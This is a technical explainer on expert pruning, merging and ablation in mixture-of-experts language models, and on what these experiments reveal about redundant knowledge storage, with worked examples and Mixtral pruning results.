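# What pruning and merging experts shows about redundant knowledge in mixture-of-experts models

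## What an expert is and how it could store knowledge

A mixture-of-experts language model keeps most of its weights in many separate small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). This design lets developers enlarge a model without much extra computation per token. But all the experts must stay in memory, so researchers have tried deleting some of them from finished models. Deleting half of the experts lowered scores only modestly on several standard tests, which raises the question of whether the knowledge in the deleted experts was also stored elsewhere in the model.

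If a model still scores well after some of its experts are deleted, the remaining experts may hold copies of the deleted knowledge. But the tests may not have covered what the deleted experts held, or the remaining experts may do the same job in a different way. Distinguishing these explanations requires some detail about what an expert computes.

### One layer, one token

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of *n* experts and a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token.

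The token arrives as a list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies *x* by a learned matrix and gets one score per expert. Under top-k routing only the *k* highest-scoring experts run. A function called softmax turns their scores into positive numbers that add up to one, the gate weights, and the layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight and adds the results. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the rule for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. In slightly different notation it is

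$$y=\sum_{i\in T_k(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T_k(x)}e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is the router's score for expert *i*, $T_k(x)$ is the set of *k* selected experts, $g_i$ is the gate weight and $E_i(x)$ is the expert's output. Some models use a different function to turn scores into weights, but the weighted sum is the same.

Take a layer with four experts and *k* = 2, and let each output be just two numbers long.

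| Expert | Router score | Gate weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| B | 0 | – | does not run |
| C | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| D | −1 | – | does not run |

The layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54). If C is deleted, the router still selects two experts, so B takes C's place, which this report calls refill. The gate weights become 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. If B's output for this token is (1, 1), the layer's output becomes about (3.64, 0.12). Deleting C therefore removes C's contribution, brings in an expert that the router had not selected, and raises A's weight by about a fifth. Every experiment that removes experts from a layer of this kind measures all of these effects together.

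### Feed-forward layers as memories

The main reason for thinking that experts hold knowledge comes from older work on ordinary, dense transformers, which have a single feed-forward network per layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading such a network as a store of keys and values. Leaving out constant terms, the network computes

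$$FF(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

with one term in the sum for each neuron. The input weights $k_i$ are the neuron's key. The more closely *x* matches the key, the larger the coefficient $f(x\cdot k_i)$, and if the match is poor the coefficient is zero. The output weights $v_i$ are the value, which the neuron adds to the result in proportion to that coefficient. The input weights detect a pattern, in short, and the output weights write something down when it appears.

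Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked 160 neurons at random, found the 25 fragments of training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. The researchers also converted each neuron's value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

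That is far above chance but far from a lookup table. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The model was also small (247 million parameters) and trained only on Wikipedia. The key-value view therefore describes what one neuron does fairly well, but it is a much weaker guide to where a fact is stored. Storing a fact probably takes many neurons in more than one layer.

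Experts in current models differ from this in one detail. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$E(x)=W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\right)$$

Each neuron here has two sets of input weights, and its coefficient is the product of two matches instead of the result of a single match (σ is a non-linear function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). The neuron still writes a fixed value, so the same interpretation applies.

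### What the router changes

If each expert is a block of such memories, the two formulas combine:

$$y=\sum_{e\in T_k(x)} g_e(x)\sum_i m_{e,i}(x)\,v_{e,i}$$

Here $m_{e,i}$ is the coefficient of neuron *i* in expert *e*. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the expert as a persistent block of memory and the router as its addressing system.

A dense layer compares every token with every key, but a mixture-of-experts layer compares a token only with the keys in the experts the router selects, so it can miss a key that would have matched well. Suppose the neurons that link Paris to France sit in one expert, and the router sends a question to that expert when it is asked in English but not when it is asked in Bengali. The model could then fail on the Bengali question even though its weights store the answer. Training can fix this by changing the router so that both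 questions reach the same expert, or by storing a second copy of the link in whichever expert the Bengali question already reaches.

The second repair would produce duplicated knowledge, meaning that more than one expert would have a usable copy. In *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) think something like this happens. Tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts may each learn it. Some designers add a shared expert, which runs for every token whatever the router selects, partly to store such knowledge in one place. This argument is based on the models' design and doesn't establish how much knowledge is actually duplicated in a trained model.

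In theory, a mixture-of-experts model can store knowledge without duplicating any of it across experts. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) considers facts that come in small dictionaries, such as cities and their countries, and sentences that follow templates, such as "X is in Y". It proves that a one-layer transformer can put each dictionary in its own expert. Attention separates the template from the subject, the router picks the expert by the template, and the expert looks up the subject. The expert needs at most $L\,|T|+N$ neurons, where *L* is the maximum length of a template, |*T*| is the number of templates for that dictionary, and *N* is a bound on the number of facts in it. Deleting an expert from this model removes exactly one kind of fact. However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist.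 When the researchers trained models on synthetic facts, experts matched tasks much more clearly if the training objective explicitly rewarded this than under standard objectives alone.

Real models seem to fall at different points in between. Jiang and colleagues recorded which experts Mixtral selected for different kinds of text, and found nearly the same distribution for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, so Mixtral has no evident biology expert to delete. The regularities they did see were closer to syntax. For instance, Mixtral kept sending the indentation in program code to the same experts.

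Training methods affect how much experts specialize. Developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so that none goes unused. A penalty computed on small batches of text forces the router to spread even a single topic across the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared this with a penalty computed over the global batch, which lets the router concentrate a topic in a few experts as long as the overall load is balanced. Experts became visibly more specialized by domain with the global penalty. The Qwen3 team adopted it, so a finding about where Mixtral stores knowledge may not hold for Qwen3.

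### Few large experts or many small ones

Most of the experiments use a handful of open models, and three of them show the range of designs.

| | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 47 billion | 30.5 billion | 106 billion |
| Active per token | 13 billion | 3.3 billion | 12 billion |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 32 | 48 | 45 |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 128 | 128 |
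| Selected per token | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Shared expert | no | no | yes |
| Neurons per expert | 14,336 | 768 | 1,408 |

The Mixtral figures come from Jiang and colleagues. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the second model, publishes its parameter counts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes that model's layers and lack of a shared expert, and *Function Over Form* (2026) gives the size of an expert in a model of this architecture and scale. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, covers the third model.

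In all three models, the experts hold nearly all the parameters. They hold about 45 of Mixtral's 47 billion, according to *Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), and about 95% in the other two, according to *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026). Deleting half the experts therefore removes close to half the model's parameters.

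A Mixtral layer and a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer have similar numbers of neurons, about 115,000 and 98,000, but Mixtral divides them among 8 experts and Qwen3 among 128. One Mixtral expert has about 176 million weights, roughly 37 times as many as one Qwen3 expert. Mixtral's router can select only 28 different pairs of experts for a token, while Qwen3's can select over a trillion sets of eight. Deleting a Mixtral expert removes an eighth of the layer's memories at once, whether or not they are related. The smaller experts of Qwen3 and GLM-4.5-Air let an experimenter remove much less at a time. They are also closer to recent practice. Pan and colleagues' table of open models includes Kimi K2, with 384 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-Next, with 512.

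### Deleting, merging and switching off

Expert pruning permanently deletes whole experts from a trained model, together with the part of the router that scores them. Expert merging replaces a group of experts with a single one, usually a weighted average of their parameters. People do both mainly to save memory.

Ablation switches a component off for a test without deleting it. Bandarkar and colleagues do this by overwriting the router's score for the target expert with the lowest score in the layer. The target then drops out of the top eight and the ninth-ranked expert replaces it, the same refill that occurs in pruning. Because nothing is deleted, the experimenter can switch off a different set of experts for every question.

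Most pruning and merging methods choose which experts to prune or merge by running the model on a sample of text, called the calibration data. Lu and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web pages, and kept the subset of experts in each layer that best reproduced the layer's original output on those passages. Such methods judge an expert only by its effect on the sampled text. An expert that matters for Bengali verse and little else will look dispensable on English web pages, and the method will delete it even though no one has shown that its knowledge is also stored elsewhere in the model.

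### Two kinds of test

Researchers then give the damaged model a set of tests, and these come in two kinds that behave quite differently.

In a multiple-choice test, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network, though some tests need one per option. The model scores the point if the right answer gets a higher probability than the two or three wrong ones, so that probability can fall a lot without changing the score.

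A generative test such as GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, requires the model to write out a solution. The model produces each token in a separate forward pass and adds it to the input for the next, so an early error can ruin the rest of the solution. If a damaged model had an independent 1% chance of making a fatal error at each token, it would complete a 100-token solution without one about 37% of the time. The same damage might barely lower its score on a multiple-choice test. So when a pruned model keeps its multiple-choice scores but does much worse at mathematics, the reason may be the form of the test as much as the kind of knowledge the experts held.

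Guessing adds a further complication. A model that knows nothing will score about 25% on questions with four options, 50% on questions with two, and close to zero on GSM8K. Chance-corrected retention puts these on one scale:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{pruned score}-\text{chance score}}{\text{original score}-\text{chance score}}$$

When Lu and colleagues deleted half of Mixtral's experts, its score on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects, fell from 67.88 to 47.30. Random guessing would score about 25, so the model kept (47.30 − 25) / (67.88 − 25), or 52%, of its above-chance performance. The ratio of the raw scores is higher, at 70%, because it includes the points expected from guessing.

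If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the corrected retention figure is the number of answers the pruned model knows divided by the number the original knew. Let *K* be the share of answers a model knows and *C* the chance score. Its expected score is *K* + (1 − *K*)*C*, and subtracting *C* leaves *K*(1 − *C*). The factor 1 − *C* is the same for both models, so it cancels in the ratio. Under this assumption, Mixtral went from knowing about 57% of the answers to about 30%. Real models also have partial knowledge, enough to rule out an option or two, so for them the figure is only an approximation.

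## What it means to call an expert redundant

The pruning literature uses "redundant" in at least two ways. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) use "knowledge redundancy" to describe stored content, meaning that several experts learn the same common knowledge. *MoNE* (2025), which replaces experts with much smaller substitutes, infers redundancy from test scores. Some pruned models matched or beat the originals on certain tasks, which the paper takes as evidence that the experts were redundant. The paper also argues that larger models contain more redundancy, because 24% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B could be removed with an accuracy loss within 1%, compared with only 16% to 20% in several smaller models.

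But an expert can be cheap to delete even if no other expert shares any of its knowledge.

### One deletion, four explanations

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, which together hold 100 facts. A benchmark has one question about each of facts 1 to 75, and the intact model answers all of them correctly. Someone deletes D, and the score is still 75. At least four arrangements would produce this result:

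- C has copies of everything D holds. A holds facts 1–25, B holds 26–50, C holds 51–100, and D holds a second copy of 51–75.
- The benchmark has no questions about D's facts. Each expert holds 25 facts, and D's are 76–100.
- Every expert holds a quarter of every fact, and the model needs any three of the quarters to answer correctly.
- D holds nothing. A, B and C hold all 100 facts between them, divided as in the arrangement with copies.

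Knowledge is duplicated only in the arrangement with copies. Where every expert holds a quarter of every fact, expert D is replaceable, but no expert could answer a question alone. Three further tests distinguish the arrangements.

| | C has copies | D's facts untested | Facts spread over all four | D holds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without D, if asked about all 100 facts | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
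| Benchmark points lost by deleting only C | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Benchmark points lost by deleting C and D | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| Average points lost by deleting A, B or C instead of D | 17 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

If D held knowledge that the original test didn't cover, questions about D's facts will reveal the loss, because the model now gets all 25 of them wrong. If C and D hold copies of the same facts, deleting C has no effect on the score while D is present but lowers it by 25 points once D is gone. Deleting an expert at random shows whether D was special. If the facts are spread over all four experts, any one of them can be deleted without lowering the score, so the harmless deletion of D doesn't distinguish it from the others.

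Aimed questions are the hardest of these tests to arrange in a real model, because nobody has a list of what an expert holds. One way around this is to put the knowledge there deliberately. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous biological knowledge into added experts and then deleting them. Just after the move, deletion lowered the score of one model, Qwen3.5, on WMDP, a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, from 81.8 to 62.9. This is a chance-corrected retention of 67%, so the rest of the model could presumably still supply much of the knowledge. In the final version, deletion lowered the score from 80.8 to 32.4, a retention of 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by only 2.9 points.

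The clearest example for the second deletion comes from attention heads, the parallel units of a transformer's attention part, in the small model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the model's margin in favour of the right name was 2.57, and that switching off the three heads mainly responsible reduced it by only 0.28. Switching off these three and their eight backups together reduced it by 1.30, although the eleven individual effects add up to only 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the individual ones.

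The effect of deleting one expert can also depend on which others are deleted. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Alex M., 2026) therefore scores deletions jointly instead of one at a time. With half the experts deleted, this method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods across the tests, against 2.42 for the next best. Such interaction doesn't prove that there are copies, because experts that each supply part of an answer also interact. In the invented example, an expert with a copy causes extra damage only when one particular partner is deleted too, while a fact spread across experts leads to extra damage whichever partner is deleted. Finding a particular partner is laborious because an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 127 candidates in its own layer and more than 6,000 in the whole model.

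Random deletions are much easier to run, and comparing against them can change how a result is interpreted. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. In Qwen3-VL, the researchers removed the experts they classed as exclusive to vision along with an equal number of the least-used experts, 24% of the total. No test score fell by more than 5 points. Removing a random set of the same size lowered the score on V\*, one of the visual tests, by 11.6 points, so the selected experts mattered less than most. In Gemma-4-26B-A4B, removing the 123 vision-exclusive experts lowered scores by 1.0 point on average, exactly as much as removing 123 random experts, so the small drop doesn't show that the vision-exclusive experts were more dispensable than others.

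Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, found an extreme case in OLMoE, an open model whose router selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer. They measured loss, the penalty a model incurs for giving the correct next token a low probability. In the early and middle layers they tested, switching off seven of the eight selected experts in one layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of about 8% in the typical probability of the correct token. In the last layer the fall was about 35%. Removing almost any set of experts from one of the earlier layers would therefore look harmless. This could be because knowledge is spread widely enough across experts that most of them can be lost, but it could equally be because the layer contributes little to most tokens. The loss was also averaged over Wikipedia text, in which few tokens depend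 on a rare fact.

Engmann and colleagues checked four statistics of how often the router selects each expert, at five layers in each of three models, and none reliably predicted which of a token's experts would do more damage when removed. Experts can still contribute very unevenly. In a model studied in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing one high-contributing expert reduced accuracy about as much as removing the 70 lowest-contributing ones, and removing the very lowest slightly raised accuracy. A single random draw of experts is a poor baseline in such a model because the result depends heavily on whether the draw includes an important expert.

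### From a harmless deletion to a copy

The argument from cheap removal to duplicated knowledge has four premises:

1. The deletion removed stored content.
2. The test included questions that require that content.
3. The score held.
4. The model did not guess the answers or infer them from other knowledge.

The conclusion is that the surviving experts hold a copy.

A deletion may remove almost nothing. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, work out how far a layer's output moves when expert *i* goes and no other expert takes its place:

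$$\text{change}=\frac{g_i}{1-g_i}\,\lVert E_i(x)-y\rVert$$

As before, $g_i$ is the expert's gate weight, $E_i(x)$ is its output and $y$ is the layer's original output. The double bars denote distance. Deleting an expert with a gate weight of 0.5 whose output lies 0.1 away from the layer's moves the layer's output by 0.1. So does deleting an expert with a gate weight of 0.05 whose output lies 1.9 away. The remaining experts nearly reproduce the first expert's output, while the second expert's output is quite different but has little weight. Song and Zheng call small damage "ambiguous by construction" for this reason. The premise also fails if the content was never in the deleted expert. It may be in the attention part, in a shared expert or in another layer.

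A benchmark can miss lost knowledge if it doesn't test the affected facts or languages, and averaging over benchmarks can also hide the loss. When Song and Zheng deleted a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its average over nine tasks rose from 61.6 to 62.1, but its score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 62.8 to 57.8. The coding tests showed no loss either.

Even on a single benchmark, an unchanged score can hide changed answers. If deleting an expert destroys five facts and the model happens to get five other questions right that it previously got wrong, the total stays the same. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between models and their quantized versions, which store weights less precisely.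 The two scores were identical in 145 cases, and in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. These comparisons involved quantization, not expert pruning, but gains and losses can cancel in the same way when experts are pruned.

Small benchmarks also can't establish that a score held. To have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models differ by less than a margin *m*, Singh calculates that one needs about

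$$n=\left(\frac{2.487\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2$$

questions, where *p* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. At 14%, the typical figure for MMLU in Singh's data, a margin of two percentage points requires about 2,160 questions. Halving the margin multiplies that by four. A pruned model that gives different answers to more of the questions needs a larger test still.

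Chance-corrected retention corrects for blind guesses but not educated ones. A model that has lost the fact that Lyon is in France may still know that people there speak French, which is enough to pick France from a list that also includes Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Requiring a written answer removes the list, but the model could still infer the country from the language. The question therefore has to test a fact that is hard to infer, such as an arbitrary date or an obscure surname.

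If all four premises are true, the surviving parts of the model can supply the content, so the deleted expert is replaceable. But the premises don't show that any surviving expert holds a copy. In the invented example, a layer that spreads every fact over four experts satisfies all four premises, even though no expert holds a usable copy. Deleting D removes a quarter of each fact, the benchmark includes those facts, the score holds, and the model doesn't guess. Showing that a copy exists requires the second deletion, or more direct evidence that a surviving expert can supply the fact without the others.

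### From damage to storage

Researchers also infer the reverse, that if deleting an expert harms the model, the expert must have held knowledge that the rest of the model lacks. Dai and colleagues reasoned this way about their own model. For each token, they barred a share of the experts with the highest router scores and let the router choose from the rest. Loss rose more than in a conventional model with the same initial loss, and they concluded that their experts were less redundant. They then disabled the shared expert and ran one more routed expert to compensate. Loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which they took to show that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts don't.

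These experiments show that the model depends on those experts. It is harder to tell whether it depends on them for knowledge, because deleting an expert does more than remove the knowledge it stores.

First, an unsuitable expert may take the vacant place. In the four-expert layer worked through earlier, deleting C and leaving its place empty would move the layer's output by 1.20. When B takes C's place and outputs (1, 1), the layer's output moves by only 0.83, but if B had output (8, −2), it would have moved by 1.74. C stored the same thing in each case. The damage in the test of barred experts therefore depends partly on how bad the router's lower-ranked choices are.

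The deletion also disturbs the hidden states, the lists of numbers that later layers receive. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into lost information and what they call spoofing, where the replacement value gives later layers wrong information about the input or a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replaced a component's output with whichever constant did the least damage. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as a zero for the median component, so most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero was spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and the proportion could be quite different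 for single experts.

Disturbed hidden states cause an additional problem in mixture-of-experts models, because the later routers read them too. Deleting an expert that helps process the wording of a question may stop a later router from selecting the expert that holds the answer. The model then gets the question wrong even though the fact is intact. Disturbance is a serious rival explanation for Dai and colleagues' result with the shared expert, whose output had been part of every token's hidden state throughout training. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a few experts whose removal wrecks the whole model, and disturbance is an even more obvious explanation for those.

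Finally, the model may still have the knowledge needed to answer but fail to give the answer in the form the scoring software expects. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's GSM8K solutions, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Pruning can cause failures of this kind. After Song and Zheng deleted half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 25.8% of its answers to a set of coding problems hit the length limit, up from 16.0%. An answer that is cut off will usually fail even if the model has the knowledge to solve the problem. Some lost abilities also return after a different prompt or a little tuning, which would be hard to explain if the deletion had destroyed the underlying knowledge.

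Bandarkar and colleagues claim to have found experts that matter for retrieving a particular fact, but they leave open whether those experts store the fact or contribute to retrieval in some other way.

### Controls for a decisive experiment

An experiment that could settle where a model keeps a piece of knowledge would need the following controls:

- Use facts whose location is known, if possible because the researchers trained them into particular experts, and check that the intact model can recall them.
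- Ask about unrelated facts in the same format. Bandarkar and colleagues do a version of this by switching off the experts identified for one question while asking another.
- Delete many random sets of experts, matched for number, layer and how often the router selects them.
- Delete suspected copies separately and together, and compare the joint damage with the sum.
- Repeat the deletion with the vacant place refilled, left empty, and filled with the least harmful constant.
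- Compare answers question by question, and decide beforehand how small a difference will count as none.
- Measure the probability of the correct answer as well as the written response, and try other prompts before counting a fact as lost.

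## Dropping experts from Mixtral and measuring what is lost

In 2024, Lu and colleagues removed two or four of the eight experts in every layer of Mixtral. They did this to both the base model and the Instruct version, which Mistral AI tuned to follow instructions. They knew of no earlier attempt to remove experts from a finished general-purpose language model without retraining it. Earlier researchers had removed experts from translation models, where an expert that serves one language is often useless for another, or had dropped experts gradually while training a model for a single task.

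### Trying every set of experts

To find the experts that best reproduce each layer's output on the C4 passages, the method runs the intact model on all 262,144 tokens and saves what goes into and comes out of every mixture-of-experts layer. For each layer it then tries every possible set of *r* experts to keep. There are 28 such sets for *r* = 6 and 70 for *r* = 4. The reduced layer processes the saved inputs, and the method measures the gap between its outputs and the saved ones:

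$$\text{reconstruction error}=\lVert F_C(X)-F(X)\rVert$$

Here $X$ stands for the saved inputs, $F$ for the full layer, and $F_C$ for the layer with only the experts in set $C$. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences over all tokens.

In the earlier four-expert layer, deleting C changes the output by 0.83 and deleting A changes it by 2.91. Deleting B or D changes nothing, because the router selected neither for that token. A search over this one token would therefore keep A and C. A search over a quarter of a million tokens keeps the experts whose contribution to ordinary web text the others can't replace.

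The search took about 90 minutes for *r* = 4. It treats each layer separately, so its choice in layer 20 ignores deletions in layers 1 to 19. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that accounts for earlier deletions. It scored slightly better with six experts kept (an average of 64.48 over eight tests, against 64.22) but worse with four (57.53 against 59.57). They attributed the worse result to overfitting the small calibration sample.

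When half the experts are deleted, tokens very often go to substitutes for the experts the router would have chosen. Suppose the intact router had used all 28 possible pairs of experts equally often. With four of the eight experts left in each layer, 6 of the 28 pairs would remain whole, 16 would lose one expert and 6 would lose both. A typical token would then go to at least one substitute in about 25 of the 32 layers.

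Lu and colleagues also tested having Mixtral skip some experts without removing any. A layer skipped the second expert whenever its gate weight fell below a set fraction of the first's, and they set the fraction so that this happened about half the time. The eight-test average fell only from 67.58 to 66.37, and GSM8K fell from 58.61 to 54.28. Mixtral can evidently do without many of its lightly weighted second experts. Most of the damage from pruning probably comes from losing experts with more weight, or from the experts that replace them.

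### Scores with half the experts gone

The eight-test average fell from 67.58 to 64.22 with six experts kept per layer and to 59.57 with four. The drop was uneven across tests, as the table shows for the base model with four experts kept. The table also includes GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt, and a baseline in which Lu and colleagues picked the experts at random. The retention figures are corrected for chance.

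| Test | Chance | Original | Searched | Random | Retention, searched | Retention, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 84.01 | 78.16 | 68.35 | 90% | 73% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 50 | 85.35 | 81.35 | 78.59 | 89% | 81% |
| WinoGrande (resolving an ambiguous reference) | 50 | 75.93 | 72.85 | 69.93 | 88% | 77% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 64.88 | 57.66 | 53.32 | 82% | 71% |
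| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 57.17 | 48.89 | 39.85 | 74% | 46% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 50 | 70.40 | 61.37 | 62.82 | 56% | 63% |
| MMLU | 25 | 67.88 | 47.30 | 49.23 | 52% | 57% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 35.00 | 29.00 | 29.20 | 40% | 42% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 58.61 | 24.87 | 0.68 | 42% | 1% |

Over the eight multiple-choice tests together, the searched model kept 88% of the raw average and 76% of the part above chance.

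Two of the rows are less reliable. Before pruning, the OpenBookQA score was only ten points above chance, so a change of one point shifts its retention by ten percentage points. On RTE, the Instruct model's score rose from 72.20 to 75.45 when the search removed half its experts, which is probably noise.

Lu and colleagues also compared their method with Wanda, which zeroes individual weights instead of deleting experts. They used it to remove two of every four weights, about as many parameters as deleting half the experts. The model pruned with Wanda scored 52.21 on MMLU, about five points higher than with expert pruning, but 14.10 on GSM8K, about eleven points lower. The Instruct model showed the same pattern. The higher MMLU score is what one would expect if the knowledge behind MMLU is spread widely and can survive partial damage. But the two methods also use different rules to decide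 what is unimportant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing weights from every expert instead of deleting whole experts.

### Random deletion and MMLU

A method that searches 70 sets per layer ought to beat one that picks experts blindly. On average it did, by 59.57 to 56.41 with four experts kept. But on MMLU, random deletion came out ahead in all four comparisons:

| Model and experts kept | MMLU, searched | MMLU, random | GSM8K, searched | GSM8K, random |
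|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 6 | 58.72 | 60.77 | 41.02 | 36.39 |
| Base, 4 | 47.30 | 49.23 | 24.87 | 0.68 |
| Instruct, 6 | 62.47 | 62.70 | 48.52 | 39.80 |
| Instruct, 4 | 52.75 | 53.68 | 30.40 | 0.76 |

This may indicate that the knowledge MMLU tests is spread fairly evenly across the experts, while mathematical ability is concentrated in particular ones. MMLU scores would then depend on how many experts are dropped and hardly at all on which ones, but dropping experts at random would usually remove some that the model relies on for mathematics.

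Knowledge can be spread across experts without being duplicated. If each fact sat in only one expert, randomly deleting half the experts would destroy half the facts. If two experts in the same layer each held a copy, a fact would be lost only when both were deleted, which happens 3 times in 14. A fact might also depend on parts stored in several layers, and then it would survive only if every part did.

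| How each fact is stored | Facts surviving, 6 kept | Facts surviving, 4 kept |
|---|---|---|
| In one expert, no copy | 75% | 50% |
| In one layer, with a copy in a second expert | 96% | 79% |
| In parts across three layers, each part with a copy | 90% | 49% |
| MMLU retention after random deletion, base model | 83% | 57% |

The measured figures rule out the possibility that every fact has a spare copy in the same layer and depends on nothing else. They are closer to the figures predicted for facts with no copies, but also not far from those for facts split into three parts, each with a copy. Extra copies raise the predicted score and dependence on more layers lowers it, so an MMLU score can't determine either number. The calculation also ignores any harm from substitute experts and disturbed hidden states, which would make storage look less redundant than it is.

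Results on the other tests are evidence against a general claim that Mixtral's factual knowledge is diffuse. ARC also tests knowledge, and the search beat random deletion there by about ten points on the easy questions and nine on the harder ones. Test software normally scores ARC by the probability of the answer's own words, but MMLU by the probability of a letter, A to D. A search that preserves the model's behaviour on web pages may protect its ability to predict likely wording, which would help on ARC and HellaSwag but much less with choosing a letter. If so, the MMLU result would reflect the limits of using C4 to choose which experts to drop, not how the model stores facts.

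Errors that accumulate over a written solution could also explain the GSM8K collapse. For a solution of 100 tokens, an added 0.9% chance of a fatal error per token would reproduce the searched model's 42% retention, and a 4.4% chance would reproduce the randomly pruned model's 1%. This fivefold difference is substantial, but general damage to the hidden states could cause it as easily as the loss of a few mathematical experts could. Randomly deleting two experts per layer still left more than 60% of the original GSM8K score in both the base and Instruct models.

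Lu and colleagues don't state how many random sets they drew or how much the scores varied between sets. If each score comes from a single draw, a two-point margin on MMLU could be due to chance. The four comparisons also aren't fully independent, because the Instruct model was fine-tuned from the base model.

The results of dropping random experts from Mixtral are especially hard to interpret because one expert matters far more than the rest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that deleting only expert 3 in layer 1 lowered MMLU from 67.83 to 42.47 and GSM8K from 57.32 to 24.34. Over five runs, deleting one random expert changed the average score on each benchmark by less than a point. Expert 3 produces enormous outputs for a few tokens, and later layers depend on these outputs to distribute attention properly. The paper attributes the damage to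 the disruption of attention, so the drop in MMLU does not measure how many facts expert 3 holds.

Deleting half the experts at random has an even chance of removing expert 3. Lu and colleagues' search almost certainly kept it, because omitting outputs that large would produce a huge reconstruction error. Their random draw probably kept it too, since the randomly halved model scored higher than a Mixtral missing only expert 3 on all seven multiple-choice tests that both papers report. On GSM8K, however, the randomly halved model scored 0.68, against 24.34 for the model missing only expert 3. Removing expert 3 left about 41% of above-chance performance on MMLU and 42% on GSM8K, while random halving left 57% and 1%. The gap between the two tests therefore depends heavily on which experts are removed, so a large gap doesn't by itself measure how concentrated an ability is.

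### Choosing the experts with mathematics problems

Lu and colleagues repeated the search using text from MATH, a collection of competition problems, instead of C4. With four experts kept, the GSM8K score rose from 24.87 to 37.07 in the base model and from 30.40 to 47.01 in the Instruct model. With six kept, the base model's score rose from 41.02 to 51.25. Both versions in each comparison had the same number of experts deleted, so the gain came entirely from keeping different ones. This is better evidence than the random baseline that experts differ in their value for mathematics. The effect is much stronger in later models. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports no loss on GSM8K when mathematical calibration guides the deletion of half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts.

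With six of the eight experts kept, the C4 and MATH searches chose the same set in only four of the 32 layers. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of how different the two kinds of text are. But random choices would match in about one layer, since there are 28 possible sets, so four is somewhat more than chance would produce. Exact agreement is also a demanding standard, because any two sets of six share at least four experts, and sets that differ by a single expert count as a mismatch.

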